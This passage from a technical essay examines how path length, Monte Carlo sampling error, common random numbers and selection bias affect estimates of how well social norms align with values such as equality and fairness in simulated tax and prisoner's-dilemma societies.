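The gap between the norms in expected final inequality grows from 0.014 after two rounds to 0.026 after ten, and approaches 0.029 with more rounds. But the difference in their alignment is this gap divided by the number of rounds, so it is largest at two rounds and then shrinks. Someone who counts differences below 0.001 as ties would find the norms tied at one round, the tax better aligned at ten, and the norms tied again at a hundred.

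When only the final state counts, the path length limits the time a norm has to take effect. In the simplified tax society, any flat tax with equal shares eventually makes everyone nearly equal, and a higher tax does so sooner. In the 2022 article, the search program stops early once it finds norms with an alignment above 0.9. To reach that level, a flat tax has to be about 30% with five transitions, 17% with ten, 9% with twenty and 2% with a hundred. A search with short paths therefore favours drastic norms, while very long paths make them hard to distinguish from mild ones.

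A deadline can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the reform that makes things worse before it improves them has state scores of 0, -0.2, -0.2 and 0.6, and the measure that helps a little every year has scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. After one or two years, the steady measure has both the better final score and the better average change. After three years, the reform is ahead on both. A government that faces an election in two years could therefore choose a different norm from one that faces an election in three, even if they agree on the value and the model.

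In both examples a designer can wait for the scores to settle, but in some systems they never do. Suppose the tax authority in the full model caught all evaders every second year instead of looking for them at random. By the rough figures for the equality norms, an evader who has just been caught belongs to the poorest group, and one year without an audit is enough to get ahead of the honest agents again. Fairness would then alternate between 1 in the years with audits and -1 in the years without. If the audits fell in even years, a path of 10 transitions would give the norms the best possible score for fairness, and a path of 11 would give them the worst.

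Simulating more paths would not help, because the audits happen in the same years on every path. Averaging the last two states would give 0 at either path length, which reasonably describes a system that punishes evaders half the time. The published model avoids this problem because it catches evaders at random, so at any moment some are rich and others poor.

Montes and Sierra mention that a society might also swing back and forth because taxes can move so much money that the rich and the poor swap places. The Gini index ignores who owns what, so an exact swap leaves it unchanged. But if states were scored by the wealth of the people who started out poor, the result could again depend on where the path ends.

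### Equilibria at other lengths

Path length also affects which strategies are in equilibrium. Montes and Sierra (2020) report that when two players care about equality and cooperate with fixed probabilities, each does best by matching the other's probability. They simulated only ten-round games, but their formulas can be evaluated for other lengths. The derivations and figures that follow are recalculations, not results from their paper.

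In a game of one round, the level form gives 1 if the players act alike and -1 if they don't. If α cooperates with probability *p* and β with probability *q*, the alignment of both players with equality is

Algn = (2*p* - 1)(2*q* - 1).

When *q* is above 1/2, the second factor is positive, so α does best by always cooperating. When *q* is below 1/2, α does best by always defecting. Matching is a best reply only if β always cooperates, always defects or cooperates exactly half the time.

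In a very long game, chance evens out. α earns 3 - 3*p* + 6*q* per round on average and β earns 3 - 3*q* + 6*p*, so the alignment approaches

1 - 6|*p* - *q*| / (2 + *p* + *q*).

This is highest when *p* = *q*, where it equals 1. Matching is then a best reply to any probability, as Montes and Sierra describe, but only in the limit of an endless game. The table shows how slowly this limit comes into view when β cooperates in 90% of rounds:

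| Rounds | α always cooperates | α also cooperates in 90% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Matching β does better than constant cooperation only after about 27 rounds. Even then, α would do slightly better by cooperating a little more often than β. The reported line of equilibria therefore exists only in endless games, and ten rounds are too few to produce it.

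For personal gain, length matters when α plays tit-for-tat after its random first move. Over *l* rounds, β's alignment with personal gain is then

-1/3 + 2/(3*l*) + *q* · (2/3 - 4/(3*l*)).

The bracket is what β gains by cooperating more. It is negative for one round, zero for two and positive for three or more. Cooperating lowers β's payoff in every round, but α can reward it only in the next round, so cooperation in the last round goes unrewarded. Among players with fixed probabilities, β should therefore never cooperate in a one-round game, does equally well with any probability of cooperating in a two-round game, and should always cooperate in a longer one.

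### Following the score over time

A designer can compare several path lengths with one simulation. A path of 10 transitions contains a path of 9, one of 8 and so on, so the simulation can show the expected score after every step. Montes and Sierra have published short videos of all the intermediate states of a sample path, one for each of the four normative systems in the 2022 article, but their tables report only the final result.

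*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* proposes indices for the trend, oscillation and stability of misalignment over time. The paper is a research agenda and gives no formulas for them. It is about misalignment with the values of a system's own members, monitored in real time. But the same three properties would be useful to measure for alignment, and simple versions of the indices are easy to compute from the state scores along a path.

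The trend could be the average change per step. The oscillation could be the sum of all movements, up or down, minus the size of the net change. The reform with the bad early years moves by 0.2 and then by 0.8, for a total of 1.0, but its net change is 0.6, so its oscillation is 0.4. The steady measure never reverses direction, so its oscillation is 0. Under the biennial audits, fairness would swing by 2 every year, so the oscillation would keep growing with the length of the path.

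A designer could measure stability by how much the score still changes in the last few steps. In the simplified tax society, equality rises by 0.186 in the first transition and by only about 0.01 in the tenth, so a longer path would hardly change the final score. If the score is still changing at the end of the path, the designer has to justify the length on other grounds.

The 2026 paper offers a starting point for justifying a choice of path length, because it distinguishes the pace at which the environment changes from the pace at which norms and values change. If a parliament rewrites its tax law every five years, the effects of the current law after twenty years are mostly hypothetical. People may also judge equality differently by then, in which case the designer would be scoring the last states by an outdated standard.

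But a path can also be too short. According to the paper, methods for revising norms should distinguish temporary misalignment from persistent misalignment, and a short path may not contain enough information to do this. Over the first two years, the reform has the same scores as a norm that makes things permanently worse.

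## How sampling affects the result

Once the path length is fixed, alignment is a definite number, but in most worlds a program can only estimate it from a random sample of paths. The method that Sierra and colleagues recommend, Monte Carlo sampling, has five steps:

1. Draw a starting state.
2. Simulate *l* transitions under the norm, drawing the agents' choices and any other chance events at random.
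3. Give the path one score, either the average of its preferences or the score of its final state.
4. Repeat until there are *m* paths.
5. Average the *m* path scores.

The random draws in step 2 must follow the probabilities the designer has chosen for the paths. Step 1 matters when the start is random, as in the tax society, because if all paths shared one randomly drawn society, the result would describe only that society. Montes and Sierra evidently drew a new society for each path. With ten evaders, a single society's fairness score can only be -1, -0.8, -0.6 and so on, so the reported baseline of -0.59 must be an average over different starts.

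Some worlds are small enough to calculate the alignment exactly, without sampling. When one player in the taxed prisoner's dilemma repeats a single action and the other chooses at random, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different games of ten rounds. Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games, so listing all the possible ones would have taken less work and given exact results. In the tax society, each of ten evaders is either caught or not in each of ten steps, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories of detection from every starting state. Barez and Torr call the exact calculation intractable in large models for this reason.

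### Counting paths, not transitions

The 2019 experiment scored 200,000 transitions for each norm, but it contained only 20,000 independent observations, one for each path. The paths are independent because each starts afresh with new random draws, but transitions on the same path are not, because each starts from the state that the previous one produced.

Treating transitions as independent can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If all ten transitions on a path always have the same score, they contain no more information than one. Counting them as ten independent observations then understates the standard error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

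With a change form, treating transitions as independent can instead overstate the error. Suppose α always cooperates in the untaxed game and β chooses at random. Half the time, β defects in the first round and relative inequality jumps from 0 to 1, but it usually falls again later. These rises and falls largely cancel within a path, so the path averages vary much less than they would if the 200,000 transitions were independent. Assuming independence would overstate the error about fivefold.

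A sample of 500 tax societies contains 100,000 agents but provides only 500 observations, because the Gini index has one value per society.

### How large the error can be

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, *S*/√*m*, where *S* is the standard deviation of the path scores. With a reasonably large sample, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true alignment. Halving the standard error takes four times as many paths. Montes and Sierra (2021) say they sample many paths to reduce the variance of the estimate.

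Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without requiring *S*. *Non-Asymptotic Monte Carlo Approximations* uses it for integrals estimated by random sampling, and it applies equally to alignment. For independent path scores between -1 and 1,

P(|estimate - alignment| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(-*m*ε²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of √(2 ln 40 / *m*), or about √(7.38/*m*):

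| Experiment | Paths | 95% margin at most |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed prisoner's dilemma, 2019 | 20,000 | 0.019 |
| Alignment equilibria, 2020 | 10,000 | 0.027 |
| Tax society, 2021 and 2022 | 500 | 0.12 |

The formula does not depend on the number of possible paths, so 500 sampled paths give the same guarantee in a large world as in a small one.

These margins cover the worst case, in which half the paths score 1 and half score -1. Most samples give more precise estimates, and the estimate must be more precise when the alignment is high. If the alignment is *μ*, the variance of the path scores cannot exceed 1 - *μ*², because no squared score exceeds 1. For the reported equality alignment of 0.95, this limits *S* to 0.31 and the 95% margin to about 0.03, a quarter of the figure in the table. For the fairness alignment of 0.93, the margin is even smaller, about 0.01, if each evader ends up in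 the poorest group independently of the others.

The same reasoning helps to separate chance from other errors. In the 2020 experiment, Montes and Sierra reported that α serves equality best by matching β, but when β cooperates in 90% of rounds, always cooperating does better than matching by 0.05. With 10,000 paths, the standard error of this difference is at most 0.0084, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

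If the tax society's baselines also come from 500 paths, the fairness baseline has a standard error of about 0.011, so chance could easily explain its distance of 0.01 from the expected value. The baseline for the product of equality and fairness is about 0.02 from its expected value. Chance is not a good explanation for that gap, because the standard error would be only about 0.004.

### A gap of 0.0026

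When α always cooperates and β plays at random, the incremental tax improves alignment with equality by 0.0026 over no tax. The worst-case margin of error for 20,000 paths is seven times that difference, which seems too large for a reliable comparison.

But over ten rounds from an equal start, the path scores in this game can only lie between -0.1 and 0, a small part of the full scale. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the scores, so it shrinks from 0.019 to 0.001. Even if both estimates were off by that much in opposite directions, their order would be correct.

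The standard error gives a more precise answer. The path scores have a standard deviation of about 0.015 under either norm (calculated from the payoffs). If each norm gets its own sample, the squared standard errors add up, and the difference between the two estimates behaves as follows:

| Paths per norm | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.00016 | Practically none |
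| 500 | 0.00098 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 12% |

With 500 paths, the estimates will probably be in the right order, but the 95% interval for the difference will include zero about one time in four. With 100 paths, the interval will include zero about four times in five.

### Using the same random draws

Most of this error comes from β's luck. If β happens to defect more often in the sample for one norm, that norm looks worse for equality. A designer can avoid this by generating β's choices once and playing the same sequences under both norms, a technique called common random numbers. For two path scores *X* and *Y*,

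Var(*X* - *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) - 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*).

The covariance between the two norms' alignment estimates is zero when each norm is sampled separately. When both norms share the same random draws, and draws that raise one estimate tend to raise the other, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference between the estimates falls.

For the two taxes, sharing sequences reduces the standard deviation of the difference from about 0.022 to 0.0004, so ten shared sequences measure the difference more precisely than 20,000 separate games for each norm. Whichever sequence β plays, the taxed game ends at least as equal as the untaxed one, and the two tie only if β always cooperates or always defects. A single shared sequence therefore gives the right order 99.8% of the time.

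According to *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, the technique works well in a wide range of models, though researchers can prove this only for a more limited class. It can also increase the variance of the difference between two norms. Suppose the program draws one number between 0 and 1, and one norm audits evaders when the number is below 0.5 while the other audits them when it is above 0.5. Every draw that raises one norm's result then lowers the other's, and sharing draws doubles the variance of the difference compared with using independent draws.

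The draws also need to stay matched across the two norms. If a program draws a number for detection only when an evader owes tax, it draws fewer numbers under a norm that exempts one group. After the first skipped draw, the same number decides different events under the two norms. In the tax society, a designer can prevent this by reserving a number for every evader in every step, whether the program needs it or not.

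### What counts as a tie

Separate samples almost never give identical estimates, even for norms with the same alignment. The one-third tax leaves every equality score in the prisoner's dilemma unchanged, but estimates from two samples of 20,000 games would still typically differ by about 0.0001 or 0.0002. Sierra and colleagues report many ties, so they must have either used the same random draws for the norms they compared or ignored differences below some unstated threshold. Sampling error cannot explain the tie they report for equality when both players choose at random, because the true difference in alignment is 0.0045, at least nine times the standard error of the estimated difference.

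Montes and Sierra (2022) face the same difficulty when they check whether adding a norm to part of a system ever lowers alignment. Their pseudocode compares two estimates and reports a failure if the second is lower by any amount. If the fine is a share of the evaded tax, the added norm cannot change anything in 14 of the 32 comparisons for the tax society, for example because it sets a fine when nobody can be caught. With fresh random draws each time, which of the two estimates is lower in these comparisons is random, and a system would pass all 14 only about once in 3,500 attempts. The best norms for equality did pass, so the program almost certainly reused random draws or allowed some tolerance, although the pseudocode includes neither.

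Riad and colleagues do state a rule for ties, but they use it to compare search algorithms rather than norms. They run each algorithm 30 times and call it tied with the best one if the p-value from a statistical test is above 0.01. This rule doesn't distinguish equal performance from too little data. For the two taxes, a test at the same level would result in a tie about nine times in ten with 100 separate games each, and almost never with 20,000.

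A better rule is to choose the smallest difference that matters to the designer, say 0.01, and call two norms tied if the whole 95% interval for their difference lies between -0.01 and 0.01. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond those limits, the comparison is undecided and needs more paths. By this rule, the two taxes are tied for practical purposes, although one is reliably better.

Small Shapley values need the same care. For the same norms, Montes and Sierra credited detection with 0.08 of the gain in equality in 2021 and 0.07 in 2022. They credited the fine with 0.41 of the gain in fairness in 2021 and 0.42 in 2022. These differences most likely come from new random draws. The fine's Shapley value for equality is only 0.01, so without an error margin it is hard to tell whether the fine contributes anything to equality.

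### Rare outcomes

When α always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the worst result for equality is that β defects in all ten rounds and α ends with nothing. This has a probability of 1/1,024, so the chance that it is absent from a sample of 500 paths is (1,023/1,024)⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 paths.

A sample with no accidents is weak evidence of safety. If 500 simulated car trips contain no accident, the probability of an accident on any one trip could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

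Sampling more paths makes a rare event more likely to appear, but does not increase its weight in the average. Suppose an ordinary trip scores 0.5 for safety and a fatal accident scores -1. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a fatal accident, the alignment falls by only 0.0015. A slightly smoother ride on all the other trips could make up for that. Because no score can be lower than -1, the designer can increase the accident's relative effect only by compressing the other scores.

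For outcomes that must not happen, it makes more sense to report their frequency alongside the alignment. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency from fewer paths by making the event more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. If the simulation raises the probability of an accident from 1/1,000 to 1/10, then 500 paths contain about 50 accidents, and each counts as 1/100 of an accident in the estimate. The standard error of the estimated frequency falls from 0.0014 to 0.00013. But the designer has to know which events in the model lead to accidents, so the method helps little with accidents that nobody anticipated.

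### When a search picks the highest estimate

The average of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of a norm's alignment if the norm was chosen in advance, but it tends to be too high if the norm was chosen because its estimate was high. Suppose 100 candidate norms all have a true alignment of 0.80, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.825 on average, even though the norm it belongs to is no better than the others.

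Let *a* be the true alignment of the best candidate. The highest estimate is at least as high as that candidate's estimate, so its expected value is at least *a*. The candidate with the highest estimate has a true alignment of at most *a*, so on average its estimate is either correct or too high. The bias grows with the sampling error and with the number of candidates that are nearly as good as the best.

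Montes and Sierra searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate systems and combines the better ones to produce new candidates. The 2022 article lists these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates in each round | 100 |
| Best candidates carried over | 5 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 500 |
| Maximum rounds without a new best candidate | 50 |
| Alignment at which the search stops | 0.9 |
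| Paths per candidate | 500 |
| Transitions per path | 10 |

A full search can thus score up to 50,000 candidates on 25 million paths, which explains why each candidate gets only 500.

The searches for equality and fairness stopped once they found a system that reached the threshold of 0.9, so they don't show that no better system exists. Montes and Sierra call the results "optimal", but they also say that they use inexact methods. The searches for the product of the two values and for compatibility never reached 0.9, so they must have ended at one of the limits on rounds, which doesn't prove that they found a maximum either.

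Noise can also end a search too early by pushing an estimate above the 0.9 threshold. If the evaders are treated as independent, a system whose true alignment with fairness is 0.89 has roughly a 6% chance of an estimate above 0.9. In a round of 20 such systems, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds the threshold is about 70%. This is not a serious concern for the published values of 0.95 and 0.93, which are far enough above the threshold.

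Carrying over the best candidates does not prevent a worse system with a lucky estimate from displacing a better one. Montes and Sierra write that it guarantees that the alignment of the most promising system will not decrease from one round to the next, but this is true only of the recorded score, and only if the program keeps that score. An inflated score also makes it harder for later candidates to set a new record, and the search ends after 50 rounds without one. If the program instead scores the survivors again in every round, lucky estimates are replaced, but the recorded score can fall.

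The bias is probably small in the published results. For the product of equality and fairness, the standard error is roughly 0.005. Even if all 50,000 candidates were equally good, the highest estimate would exceed their true alignment by only about 0.02. This bias could explain about half of the gap between the reported 0.66 and the 0.62 obtained by multiplying the two separate alignments, and rounding could explain some of the rest.

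A designer can remove the bias by simulating fresh paths for the winner and reporting only their average. These paths played no part in the choice, so their average isn't biased upward. A final sample of 20,000 paths would add less than 0.1% to the computation a full search requires. Riad and colleagues do something similar by running their Monte Carlo sampling, with 5,000 iterations, after the search has finished.

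If several candidates are close, the designer can compare the best five on a second set of paths with shared draws, then estimate the chosen system's alignment on a third set. Reusing the second set for the final figure would bring back a little of the bias, because that figure would again be the highest of several estimates.
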